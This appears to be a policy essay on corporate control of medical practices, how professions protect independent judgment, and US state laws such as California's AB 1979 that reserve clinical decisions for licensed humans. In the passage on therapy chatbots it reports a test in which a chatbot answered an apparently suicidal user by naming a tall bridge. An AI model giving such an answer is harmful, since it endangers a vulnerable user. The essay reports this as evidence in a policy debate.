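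Oregon's SB 951, also from 2025, does address them. It generally stops a doctor from owning a practice while working for the company that manages it. The law has numerous exceptions, management companies may still own minority stakes in practices, and existing arrangements have three years to comply. Olgin (2026), in *Oregon ER doctors win a 'David and Goliath' battle*, reports that when a national staffing firm tried to take over a Eugene emergency group's contract with area hospitals, the local doctors opposed the move under the new law and won.

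Like California's law, Vermont's Act 133, in force since 1 July 2026, bans interference by private equity groups and hedge funds. It also covers staffing levels and clinical standards, and it makes health care facilities and management companies report who owns them. Its most useful provision for enforcement lets affected health care providers sue for damages and legal fees, so a doctor does not have to persuade a board or an attorney general to take up the case.

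Other states rejected similar proposals. North Carolina considered a bill that would have stopped practice owners from co-owning their management company with lay investors, but it failed in June 2026. DLA Piper also lists failed bills in Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire and Washington.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has reached settlements with companies. Aspen Dental, which manages dental practices, agreed in May 2026 to pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 to consumers. It may no longer hire or evaluate clinical staff, set their pay, direct their schedules or charge fees based on a practice's revenue, and it must accept 36 months of monitoring. The case also involved allegations of misleading advertising.

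In June 2026 Carbon Health settled for $4.5 million. Besides the loan terms, Bonta objected that the management company had complete authority over hiring, firing and paying clinicians, and that it could select new owners for the practices after certain events. There were separate allegations about billing and consumer contracts. Carbon Health is in bankruptcy, so it is uncertain how much the companies will pay. DLA Piper suggests this may be partly why the settlement also makes Carbon Health's co-founder, Eren Bali, personally liable.

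These settlements penalize companies and an executive, which medical boards have rarely been able to do, but they bind only the parties. Nelson (2026), a lawyer who advises the industry, calls the attorney general's approach "regulation by ambush" in *Where Is California Heading on the Corporate Practice of Medicine?*. Nelson says that clients are already rewriting contracts to match the settlements, although the settlement terms reflect each company's bargaining position and finances. The complaint is reasonable, and a court ruling would help.

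### Can a power break the law if nobody uses it?

Surrey's case, *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, may produce one. The case concerns reserved control, meaning a contractual power over a practice that matters even if nobody uses it. The trial court decided that WCE broke the law when it used its replacement power to get a doctor fired. Ropes & Gray's *California AG Challenges the Enforceability of Succession Agreements in CPOM Models* (2026) quotes the court's objection to WCE's unfettered discretion to move the practice "from a doctor they disagreed with to a doctor of their choosing". The court added that even the presence of such agreements was unlawful, because they put doctors "in an untenable position". According to the law firm Benesch, no court has directly decided whether simply having the power is illegal. WCE appealed, and the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026.

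Bonta's brief to the appeal court argues that a company's power to replace a practice's owner is illegal even if the company never uses it. California courts already ask whether a company "exercises or has retained the right to exercise control" over a practice, so the law covers unused powers. A company that can replace the owner controls the employment of at least one doctor, and it can influence every other decision in the practice through the owner. Owners know they can be replaced, so they have a reason to please the company even without a threat, and an owner who tries to dismiss the management company loses the practice.

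If Bonta is right about how owners behave, waiting for proof of interference would miss the cases where the pressure works best, because an owner who gives the company what it wants in advance leaves no refusal or dismissal for a court to examine. The same could be true of other powers the company reserves, such as the right to change the settings of a practice's clinical software.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) objects that Bonta goes further than the legislature or the courts have, including the trial court in this case. It also notes that the brief has no value as precedent.

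The California Medical Association agrees that WCE broke the law by using its power as it did, but it opposes a categorical ban on such powers. It argues that controlling who owns a practice does not always mean controlling its medical decisions, since the practice could have other directors, an independent chief medical officer and clinical policies that survive a change of owner. The association also worries that a ban would affect other organizations, because almost every friendly physician arrangement has some clause about replacing the owner. Many of the organizations behind these arrangements are not seeking profit. Non-profits in California use them to provide federally funded care to frail elderly people and to people with HIV. The association wants courts to consider who the managers are, how they set up the practice and why they wanted the power.

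Bonta has the better argument about an unlimited power like WCE's. The safeguards the association describes would last only as long as the owner kept them, and it admits that a new owner could make changes to suit the company. It even accepts that, under a case-by-case approach, there might be a violation "in virtually all circumstances" where a company can remove an owner for any reason at any time. If so, a clear rule would produce nearly the same results at much lower cost, which matters when enforcers bring so few cases.

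The association's argument is more persuasive when the company's powers are limited. A company that can act only when an owner dies or loses their licence has little influence over an owner who is alive and practising. DLA Piper suggests that contracts list the triggering events and either name a successor in advance or let the practice's own doctors choose one. That would keep the practice running without making the owner's position depend on the company's approval.

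### What would doctors lose without management companies?

Running a medical practice has become difficult because doctors have to deal with insurers, electronic records and payment schemes that depend on quality measures. Rooke-Ley and colleagues, who are critical of management companies, list several reasons why doctors still sign up with them. The companies take over administration and bring money for technology. They can also negotiate higher payments from insurers by combining many practices. Some doctors also want to sell their practice when they retire, and an investor may pay more than a younger colleague could.

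Nelson argues that the bans themselves created the need for management companies. Lay investors could not own practices, so doctors struggled to raise capital or hire good managers, and management companies provided both. By his rough count, at least six dozen public companies now use some version of this model. He predicts that if states broke it up, many practices would sell to hospitals and insurers, which have their own ways of pressuring doctors.

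This is a good argument for allowing management companies, but a weaker one for giving them power over the owner. A bank that lends to a restaurant may insist on seeing the accounts and can seize the equipment if the restaurant defaults, but it normally can't replace the chef over the menu. Still, investors may charge more, or stay away, if they have less control. DLA Piper warns that lenders may see weaker succession rights as a risk. Oregon should eventually provide some evidence of how investors respond, since its law lets them stay in medicine but gives them less power over practices.

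### Do the bans improve care?

Research on company ownership gives some reason for concern. Rooke-Ley and colleagues cite studies showing that prices rose by 11% after private equity firms bought practices in dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology, and by 70% in neonatology. Bonta's brief cites a 55-study review that found mixed effects on quality, with more evidence of harm than of improvement. Some research found better outcomes at fertility clinics, the kind of practice that WCE manages.

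Bonta also cites studies in which deaths rose in nursing homes and hospital emergency departments under private equity ownership. These studies are less relevant here because lay companies can often own nursing homes and hospitals openly, without relying on a friendly doctor. A stricter ban on lay ownership of medical practices might not have prevented the harm.

There is less evidence on whether doctors are freer. Journalists have reported that doctors at practices run by Optum complained of pressure to see more patients and of standard protocols that left less room to adapt care to each one. According to Fuse Brown, UnitedHealth also sent its doctors long checklists of possible diagnoses that could bring the insurer extra payments if recorded. The doctors often disagreed with the suggestions. But the California Medical Association cites AMA figures showing that burnout fell and job satisfaction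 rose as more doctors joined medium and large organizations, though this could have happened for other reasons.

Studies of ownership cannot show whether states with strict bans have better care or more independent doctors, because they compare owners rather than laws. Rooke-Ley and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even the direct effects of management companies had not been studied extensively. A simple comparison of strict and lenient states would also be hard to interpret. If companies in a strict state can get much the same control by contract, similar results in both might mean that the ban is useless, or only that nobody has enforced it.

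## How do other professions protect judgment?

Law offers a better test of ownership bans than medicine does, though still an imperfect one. Arizona and Utah both relaxed their bans on lay ownership of law firms in 2020, and their regulators have counted complaints since then. Professions also protect judgment by banning instructions to the professional, conflicts of interest, or quotas, or by requiring the professional to sign for the work personally.

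### Lawyers and lay owners

US lawyers follow rules of conduct that each state adopts, usually based on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). The ownership ban is in the ABA's Model Rule 5.4. According to Quimbee's *Model Rule of Professional Conduct 5.4*, a lawyer may not share legal fees with a nonlawyer, form a partnership with one to practise law, or let someone who recommends or pays the lawyer direct the lawyer's judgment. A lawyer also may not practise in a for-profit company if a nonlawyer owns any of it, serves as an officer or has the right to control the lawyers' judgment.

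The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Tenn. R. Sup. Ct. 5.4* bars a lawyer from practising in a for-profit firm if someone without a law licence has a right to control the lawyer's decisions. On this wording, the lawyer breaks the rule even if nobody ever uses that right. California's attorney general makes roughly the same argument about medical practices in the dispute about reserved control.

Critics say the ban on lay ownership of law firms keeps out money and technology that could make legal help cheaper. Arizona's highest court agreed and repealed the ban, having decided that it was an economic restriction and not an ethical rule, according to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025). A firm with lay owners there now needs a licence from the court and a compliance lawyer. Utah set up a "sandbox", a temporary scheme that exempts approved businesses from the ownership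 ban, the rule that only lawyers may practise law, or both.

The number of licensed firms in Arizona then grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 by April 2025. Utah narrowed its entry rules, and the number of businesses in its sandbox fell from 39 to 11 over the same period.

### What happened to complaints?

By January 2024, businesses in Utah's legal regulatory sandbox had provided 76,216 services, and the regulator had received 14 complaints. Nine of them, or one for every 8,468 services, alleged a harm that the regulator tracks, such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary purchase. This rate seems low, but Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025) point out in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* that nobody systematically collects equivalent data on ordinary legal services. Clients may also not realize that they got bad advice. The regulator audited the quality of some services,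 with satisfactory results, but it carried out only three audits.

The State Bar of Arizona took disciplinary action against two licensed firms and two compliance lawyers in 2024, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025). The state had 114 licensed firms at the end of that year. One firm had broken rules on fee agreements and advertising, and the other had problems managing cases, keeping clients informed and supervising staff. As the court describes them, neither case involved an owner telling a lawyer how to handle a matter.

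Journalists found more problems than the regulators had. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) summarizes a newspaper series by Laura Gersony, who reported that more than a dozen licensed firms faced accusations of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. Only two had been disciplined, both mildly. Some firms worked more like call centers, passing cases to lawyers around the country and doing little legal work themselves. Several members of the committee that advises the court on licences also earned money by counselling applicants. The state's chief justice, Ann Timmer, defended the program and told Gersony it was "unrealistic to think that we can monitor people all the time".

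Both accounts could be true, since formal complaints can be rare even if some firms treat clients badly. At least half of the licensed firms do business in other states, so an unhappy client in Alabama might never think to complain in Arizona.

Bell (2026), in *ACJA Forum Comment*, claims that licensed firms with lay owners attract markedly fewer complaints per lawyer than other firms, but gives no figures. Bell, a lawyer on the licensing committee, was arguing against tighter limits that the State Bar wanted. News From The States reports that the bar received nearly 3,000 complaints in 2024 in a state with 26,000 lawyers. That is between 11 and 12 complaints per 100 lawyers, and only about one complaint in six led to an investigation. A fair test of Bell's claim would need the same rate for lawyers at the licensed firms, adjusted for the type of work, because many of these firms handle personal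 injury cases, which may produce more disputes than work such as drafting contracts.

Arizona has since tightened its rules. Under the Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026), firms must provide some legal services themselves, and licensing them must at least partly benefit people in Arizona. The committee must also check that an applicant's governance lets its lawyers act independently. This check addresses interference directly, but it relies on what applicants put in their policies. The court turned down no applicants in 2024, but in 2026 it refused DMX Partners a licence against the committee's advice. *Alternative Business Structure Application of DMX Partners, LLC* (2026) lists too weak a connection to Arizona among the court's reasons.

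The benefits of lay ownership are also uncertain. Rasa Legal, one of Arizona's licensed firms, told the state's judicial council that it can clear a client's criminal record for $250 because outside investors paid for its technology. But a Utah court committee concluded in February 2026 that no firm with lay owners had shown a measurable effect on access to justice. The committee also complained that overseeing the sandbox took a lot of staff and money (Utah Supreme Court, *Full Committee Meeting*, 2026). The sandbox is due to close in autumn 2027.

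So the two states' experience gives little reason to fear that lay ownership quickly ruins legal services. But it gives no direct evidence about whether lawyers stay independent, because clients rarely know whether an owner influenced their lawyer's advice.

### The Halmer ruling

The European Union's highest court has accepted that a state need not wait for such evidence. Daniel Halmer, a German lawyer who also runs a legal technology company, founded a law firm that the Munich bar licensed in 2020. The next year the firm transferred 51 of its 100 shares to an Austrian company that was not licensed to practise law in Germany or Austria, so the bar revoked the firm's licence (Chambers, 2023). The firm argued that the German ban on outside owners was unlawful.

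In December 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *A holding by purely financial investors in a law firm* that a member state may stop purely financial investors from holding shares in a law firm. Such a ban restricts the freedom to set up a business in another member state and the free movement of capital, both of which EU law protects, but the court held that protecting lawyers' independence justifies it.

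The court reasoned that an investor who only wants a return may put short-term profit ahead of clients' interests, and that a lawyer who depends on that investor's money may find it hard to resist. According to Legal Futures' *CJEU*, the judges considered it appropriate to stop such investors from "having the capacity to influence" a firm's decisions. Like the Tennessee rule, this applies even before anyone has used their influence.

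Huberfeld's objection to the medical doctrine also applies here, since lawyers who own firms want profits too. The best answer, as in medicine, is that licensed owners can lose their licences. That justifies letting states ban outside investors, but it does not show that a ban works better than Arizona's licensing. The ruling leaves each member state free to choose whether to impose a ban.

### Management companies arrive in law

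Investors in American law firms have begun to copy the management company arrangement familiar from medicine. The Utah committee describes a plan that the large firm McDermott Will & Schulte introduced to split itself in two, with its lawyers in one organization and a separate management company handling work such as marketing and computer systems. The committee observed that this gives big firms a way around the ban that non-profits and small firms may not have. Welk (2026) reports in *Local Law Firm Lands Private Equity Backing* that Wood Smith Henning & Berman, based in Santa Monica, became one of the largest national firms to take private equity money through a management company in November 2026.

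Akers reports in *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms* that the court kept its ban on such ownership on 2 October 2026 but left room to reconsider it. Illinois went further with a law that forbids sharing fees with investor-owned firms from other states and, according to Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry*, attempts to restrict law firms' use of management companies. The restriction's success will probably depend on whether regulators look at the contracts, as North Carolina's medical board does.

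### Bans on instructions

A ban on instructions forbids outsiders to direct a professional's decisions but does not restrict ownership. One example is the part of Rule 5.4 about people who recommend or pay lawyers. When someone other than the client pays the lawyer, Model Rule 1.8(f) also requires that the client give informed consent, that the payer not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and that the lawyer keep the client's information confidential. Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment and candid advice regardless of who pays.

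When a driver causes an accident, the driver's insurer may hire a lawyer to defend the case. If the insurer wants to avoid paying for an expert witness but the lawyer thinks the driver needs one, the lawyer must advise the driver honestly, even if the insurer objects and might send its next case elsewhere. But the insurer can also pressure the lawyer without giving instructions, for example by setting a tight budget, and it is harder to say when a budget becomes interference.

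In Germany, the national medical association's model code forbids doctors to take instructions from non-doctors about medical decisions. Regional medical chambers adopt and enforce their own versions of the code, and professional courts handle serious cases. A hospital run by lay managers can employ doctors, but the managers may not tell them how to treat a patient.

The German rule is more precise than an ownership ban, and it applies equally to a charity, a hospital and an investor. But it covers only instructions from non-doctors, so a lay owner can get around it by appointing a medical director who shares its aims and letting the director give the orders. Some Germans want ownership limits as well. The law firm Heuking (2025) reports that the Halmer ruling renewed a debate about financial investors in medical care centers, though the ruling concerned only lawyers.

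Another weakness is that the duty to refuse an improper order falls on the professional. The chambers, like American medical boards, have little power over a lay manager who gives one. It is hard to measure how well these rules work, since a doctor or lawyer who obeys an improper order is unlikely to report it.

Some American reformers would nevertheless rely on such rules instead of a full ownership ban. The District of Columbia first allowed lay owners in 1991, provided the firm does only legal work and everyone follows the professional rules. Lawyers with a financial interest or a managerial role are responsible for the lay owners' conduct. In February 2026, Utah's committee listed options that included a 49% limit on lay ownership and an express ban on interference with lawyers' judgment. By April, though, a work group of the committee doubted whether reform should stay a priority, according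 to the Utah Supreme Court's *Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

### Auditors and their clients

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays the auditor. Banning auditors from taking money from clients would leave nobody to pay for the audit, so the law limits the ways the relationship can go wrong.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Enron had also paid its auditor large consulting fees, which gave the auditor a reason not to upset management. The Act bars auditors of public companies from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. An auditor who kept a client's books would be checking their own work. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years, before the relationship with the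 client becomes too comfortable. A committee of directors who are independent of management hires the auditor and sets the fee.

The Act also forbids a company's officers and directors to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, can take executives who do this to court, so the auditor is not the only one at risk. A similar rule for doctors would punish the manager who gave the order.

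The Act's other main contribution was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors visit audit firms and examine a selection of finished audits. Because they don't have to wait for a complaint, this is a much better way of finding bad work than the system for lawyers. In the early 2020s, inspectors found that firms had signed their opinions without enough evidence in a growing share of inspected audits, though results later improved.

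These results suggest that auditors can satisfy detailed rules about conflicts of interest and still exercise poor judgment, but they don't measure independence. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the results don't represent all audits. A poorly supported opinion may still be correct, and an auditor may collect too little evidence for reasons such as pressure from the client, a tight deadline or trust in a figure that nobody checked.

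### The engineer's seal

Engineering relies more on personal responsibility. In the United States, many designs for buildings, bridges and other public works need the seal of a licensed professional engineer before construction can begin. Engineers may seal only work they prepared or work done under their "responsible charge", which broadly means direct control and personal supervision. State licensing boards enforce the rule and can suspend or revoke a licence.

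Suppose a contractor brings an engineer finished drawings for a footbridge and offers a fee for sealing them. The engineer reviews them for an hour and finds no mistakes. The National Society of Professional Engineers would not regard this as responsible charge, because the engineer took no part in the design and only reviewed the result. Someone who sees only the finished drawings doesn't know which alternatives the designer rejected or which assumptions went into the calculations. State rules vary, and some let an engineer adopt another person's design after a thorough review.

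The seal gives the engineer leverage over an employer. The employer can argue with or dismiss an engineer who refuses to seal a design, but cannot build it without finding another engineer willing to take responsibility. The engineer also has a strong personal reason to refuse, because their name on the drawings makes it easy to trace a failure to them.

An engineer can apply a seal in seconds, and nothing on the drawing shows how carefully they checked it. Boards discipline engineers for "plan stamping", or sealing work they did not supervise, but they usually investigate only after a complaint or an accident, and nobody knows how much stamping goes undetected. Many states also exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so a large part of the profession never uses a seal. Little evidence separates the effect of the seal from the effects of building codes, inspections and lawsuits.

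### Pharmacists and quotas

Professionals can be free to make their own decisions and still have too little time to make them well. Pharmacists check prescriptions for wrong doses and dangerous combinations, and large chains have an interest in how many they process. If a chain expects 15 prescriptions an hour, each gets four minutes. A pharmacist who spends 12 minutes on the phone with a doctor about a suspicious dose falls three prescriptions behind. The target discourages such calls even though nobody has ordered the pharmacist to ignore the dose.

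California bars community pharmacies from setting such quotas for work that requires a pharmacist's or pharmacy technician's licence. The ban covers fixed numbers and formulas that measure how often an individual does a task, such as filling prescriptions or giving vaccinations, or how much revenue the individual brings in. Pharmacies may still assess competence and quality of care if they don't use quotas to do it. The state's board of pharmacy enforces the law. Because the board licenses pharmacies as well as pharmacists, it can act against the business that set the quota, whereas medical boards usually can't act against a management company.

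The distinction between counting and assessing matters because employers have good reasons to assess performance. A pharmacist who fills very few prescriptions may be careful or may be slow, and the employer should be allowed to find out which. An employer's target for how often staff follow AI advice also relies on counting individual decisions, though this law was not written with such targets in mind.

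A quota is easier to prove than most kinds of pressure, since the employer normally has to write it down or tell staff about it. But a chain can create similar pressure without a quota by putting one pharmacist on a shift that needs two, so that the pharmacist has to rush to keep up with the queue. California later gave the pharmacist in charge of each pharmacy a say over staffing, which suggests that legislators did not think the quota ban was enough. Good evidence is lacking on whether the ban has reduced errors or made pharmacists more willing to question a prescription.

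Each technique deals with a different source of pressure:

| Technique | Example | Protects mainly against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership ban | Lawyers, Rule 5.4 | Investors who put profit before clients | Control through management contracts |
| Ban on instructions | Lawyers' rules on payers; German doctors | Direct orders from outsiders | Indirect pressure; orders passed on by a fellow professional |
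| Ban on conflicts and improper influence | Auditors, Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Financial ties to the client and pressure from its executives | The client still pays |
| Personal sign-off | Engineers, seal and responsible charge | Work that no qualified person controlled | Signing without real involvement |
| Ban on quotas | California pharmacists | Targets that leave no time for judgment | Understaffing |

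## Which laws say that a human professional must decide?

A non-delegation rule requires a licensed human, not software, to make a given decision. Requiring an engineer to seal a design, even one drawn entirely by software, has a similar effect. Several US states now have non-delegation rules written with AI in mind, covering insurers that refuse to pay for treatment, hospitals that give clinicians AI advice, and lawyers.

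These rules vary in strength. Some reserve a decision for a qualified person. Others only forbid an organization from deciding on the basis of AI output alone, so a person must take part but may contribute little. AB 1979, California's new law on AI advice in health care, began as a near-total ban, but its final version requires only that clinicians remain able to judge for themselves.

### Insurers that refuse to pay

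American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before an expensive treatment, and refuse approval if they consider the treatment medically unnecessary. An insurer usually saves money by refusing, and software lowers the cost of issuing refusals. The California Assembly Health Committee's analysis of AB 1979 mentions a class action in which the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of illegally using algorithms instead of medical professionals to deny claims.

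California's SB 1120 has applied to health plans and insurers since January 2025. They may use AI to help review requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. California law already reserved these refusals for licensed professionals, so insurers could not leave them to clerks, and SB 1120 made clear that they cannot leave them to software either. The state's insurance regulators enforce the law and can inspect the software.

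SB 1120 does not stop software from approving a request automatically. This makes sense, because the insurer loses money if the software approves a request by mistake, but a mistaken refusal can leave a patient untreated.

Nebraska's law bars insurers from using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary. According to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, Washington also forbids relying solely on AI, and requires a licensed or qualified health professional to make the final decision to refuse care. Utah requires the professional to use independent medical judgment instead of relying on the AI's recommendation.

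Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a back operation because most similar patients recovered with physiotherapy. A reviewer who reads the recommendation and glances at one line of the patient's record arguably complies with a rule against relying solely on AI. SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider what the surgeon wrote, which may show that physiotherapy has already failed. A reviewer could still do this carelessly in a few seconds, so what counts as a real review is a separate problem.

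Legislators can tighten a ban on decisions based solely on automated output by also regulating decisions based primarily on it. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes one such bill, SB 947, which the governor later signed. It bans employers from disciplining or dismissing staff based solely on an automated system's output. If an employer relies primarily on the output, a human must corroborate it.

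The insurance laws fit the older tradition well, since they stop a payer from overruling a doctor unless a qualified person has reviewed the case. But they don't protect a doctor or nurse who disagrees with software their own hospital bought.

### How AB 1979 changed

Mia Bonta, a member of the California assembly, introduced AB 1979 in February 2026. The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it.

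The version of 19 March would have banned hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI for any activity that required a licensed professional's judgment, including assessing patients, teaching them about their condition and handing them over to a colleague. A hospital would probably have had to switch off its sepsis alert, because the alert helps staff assess patients. The union wanted a "human in command" and opposed a "human in the loop" if that meant that the AI did the real work and a clinician signed it off. Willful or repeated violations by a hospital would have been a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to 180 days in jail, or both.

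Mia Bonta cited a 2023 experiment in support of the bill, in which clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time without AI and 62% of the time with help from a systematically biased model. The result is a good reason to worry about bad software but a weaker argument for simply putting clinicians in charge, because the clinicians in the experiment were in charge and the biased model still made them less accurate.

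The California Hospital Association objected that the ban would affect "virtually every health care interaction", including alerts already built into patient records. The California Medical Association objected that it would stop doctors from using AI even under their own supervision. In April the Assembly Health Committee narrowed the ban to AI that would "replace" professional judgment. Opponents thought the new wording was too vague to help. A sepsis alert, for example, could be said either to replace a nurse's judgment about which patient to see first or merely to inform it.

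The Assembly's privacy committee then rewrote the rule. The Medical Board of California explained that the new wording was a response to the opposition. Under the version of 23 April, a hospital would have had to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on AI output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on it. The hospital could have kept its sepsis alert, but staff would have needed a further reason to start treatment, such as an examination or a blood test. Violations would also have counted as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 15 in May.

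The ban on decisions based solely on AI addressed deference directly, because a hospital would have broken it if a clinician simply accepted the output. Scripps Health, a San Diego hospital system, objected that the bill put hospitals in an "untenable position" by making them ensure that individual clinicians did not rely solely on AI, according to the legislative analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). Scripps had a point, because a hospital cannot easily tell whether a doctor who agreed with an alert had thought about it. But hospitals control much of what makes deference likely, such as how many patients each nurse has and whether an alert links straight to a set of orders.

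The Senate weakened the duty in two steps. In June it changed the requirement that a professional "exercises" judgment to one that the professional "retains the ability to exercise" it. Staff of the Senate Health Committee then criticized the bill's definition of a clinical decision, which included patient education but did not mention treatment. They said the bill could protect judgment without defining a clinical decision. On 2 July the Senate removed the definition and the ban on decisions based solely on AI. It also replaced the duty to "ensure" with a duty to take "reasonable steps to ensure", which largely met Scripps's complaint. The *Bill Analysis* (2026) written for the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, calls these amendments "moderately significant".

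### What the enacted law requires

The final text of California's AB 1979 requires a health facility, clinic, doctor's office or group practice to take reasonable steps so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI advice informs a patient's care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

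The law defines a clinical decision support system as AI that gives "a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" to help with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A machine-learning sepsis alert qualifies. The July definition also covered automated systems built from ordinary statistics. A simple checklist that counts abnormal vital signs may now fall outside the law, although a hospital can enforce it as strictly as an AI alert. The law's definition also excludes systems for booking, payment and patient education, as long as the work does not require a licence. The nurses' union originally wanted to keep AI out of patient education altogether.

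The duty to preserve a clinician's judgment does not require the clinician to decide, so it is not strictly a non-delegation rule. Two bans in the law come closer. A hospital may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. It also may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work, for example by telling an assistant without a nursing licence how to assess a patient. The first ban partly repeats older law, since California already allowed only licensed humans to practise medicine. The second is more useful because it stops a hospital from replacing a nurse with software and a cheaper employee.

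The words "retains the ability" apply more clearly when an employer forces professionals to follow an AI's recommendations than when professionals choose to defer to them. A hospital that disciplines doctors for rejecting an alert has probably not complied, but one that lets its doctors reject alerts probably has, even if they never do. It is less clear whether the words cover loss of skill. A doctor who has forgotten how to recognize sepsis unaided has lost the ability to judge in the ordinary sense, but a court is unlikely to read the law as a duty to keep staff in practice.

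The law may also protect nurses less than doctors. It covers professionals "acting within their scope of practice", meaning the work their licence allows. At UC Davis, nurses needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. The law's text could support either side in a dispute over such a policy. A hospital could argue that whether to withhold treatment is the doctor's decision, which the doctor remains free to make. A nurse could answer that assessing patients is part of nursing, and that an assessment is pointless if she must follow the alert regardless.

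The law doesn't define "reasonable steps". They might include a written policy that staff may depart from the software's advice, training on its known weaknesses, and enough time to examine patients. SB 503, which Newsom signed at the same time, should help with the training. According to Reed Smith, it requires developers to tell hospitals how they tested a system, what data they used to train it, and how they recommend using and monitoring it. But AB 1979 doesn't require the hospital to pass this information on to the nurse who receives the alert.

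### Who would enforce it against a hospital?

The July version let the authorities that license hospitals and clinics punish violations. On 20 August the Senate removed that power and moved the rule from the Health and Safety Code, which contains the hospital licensing laws, to the Business and Professions Code. The Senate's analysis says only that the amendments "remove various enforcement provisions". The California Hospital Association had opposed earlier versions but ended up neutral. Scripps and Epic, which makes the sepsis model described earlier, were still listed as opponents that week.

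The enacted law names the two state medical boards as enforcers when a doctor violates it. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant licensing board can ask a court to stop it. The law also preserves boards' and agencies' other existing powers. But it names nobody to act when a hospital fails to take reasonable steps, which is the most likely violation.

California's Unfair Competition Law may offer another route, because it allows lawsuits over any unlawful business practice. The attorney general could try to use it against a hospital that ignored AB 1979. Patients or staff might sue too, but they could win only a court order and the return of money, not damages. The hospital would surely point out that legislators had deleted a clause that expressly allowed such cases.

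As with corporate ownership, the medical boards can discipline the doctor but not the company. AB 1979 does not list management services organizations among those who owe the duty, so one could choose a practice's software and set its thresholds while the doctor who owns the practice on paper answers to the board. Vermont's private equity law, by contrast, lets health care providers sue for damages. California's legislature also passed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who override AI, but Newsom vetoed it the day he signed AB 1979.

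### Lawyers and arbitrators

Lawyers had a kind of non-delegation rule before legislators addressed the issue. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association explained how its existing model rules apply to generative AI. A lawyer may use AI to draft or research, but may not rely on AI alone to give legal advice, negotiate or do other work that calls for a lawyer's judgment. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators can discipline lawyers under their own versions of the rules.

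How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. If AI summarizes a large set of contracts, for example, a lawyer who has already checked its accuracy by hand on a smaller sample may not have to read every contract. This is more permissive than the engineers' rule of responsible charge, under which reviewing finished work is not enough. It is also more practical, because reading every contract would remove most of the benefit of using AI. The risk is that the sample contains only ordinary contracts and the AI misses an unusual clause in one the lawyer never reads.

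California's SB 574 covers arbitrators as well as lawyers. The version the state senate passed in January 2026 barred arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. It also required them to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record. This is stricter than the rule for lawyers, with good reason, because a client can dismiss a lawyer or get a second opinion, but courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award, even if the arbitrator got the law wrong.

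*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a new law that stops lawyers from "fully handing over" their central tasks to AI, including writing briefs and exercising legal judgment. The word "fully" leaves the same room for argument as "solely" does in the insurance laws, since a lawyer who changes two sentences of an AI-written brief could argue that they did not fully hand it over.

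### The case for letting software decide

Non-delegation rules take up professionals' time, and some patients will go without care if they have to wait for a human. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 903 on 30 September 2026.

SB 903 would have reserved psychotherapy for licensed professionals and stopped them from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions. AI could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the result. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad, citing, for example, the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results. He invited legislators to try again with a narrower bill.

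Screening shows why he might worry. Suppose a clinic sends a depression questionnaire to 3,000 patients a year, and a therapist spends two minutes approving each result. That takes 100 hours a year, mostly on people who are well, and the therapist could have spent that time treating patients. A narrower rule might require human approval only when an answer suggests a risk of suicide or the score passes a threshold.

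The evidence on therapy chatbots is mixed. The Assembly Health Committee's analysis describes a Stanford test in which a user told a chatbot that they had just lost their job and asked about tall bridges, and the chatbot expressed sympathy and then named one. The same analysis reports a clinical trial of another chatbot, Therabot, in which symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression. SB 903 would have kept companies from offering either chatbot as therapy without a licensed professional.

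Utah is testing whether AI can prescribe. The state lets companies apply for temporary relief from its rules to try out AI products, as its sandbox did for legal services. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that one company's AI could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. A newer pilot began on 5 October and allows an AI from Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

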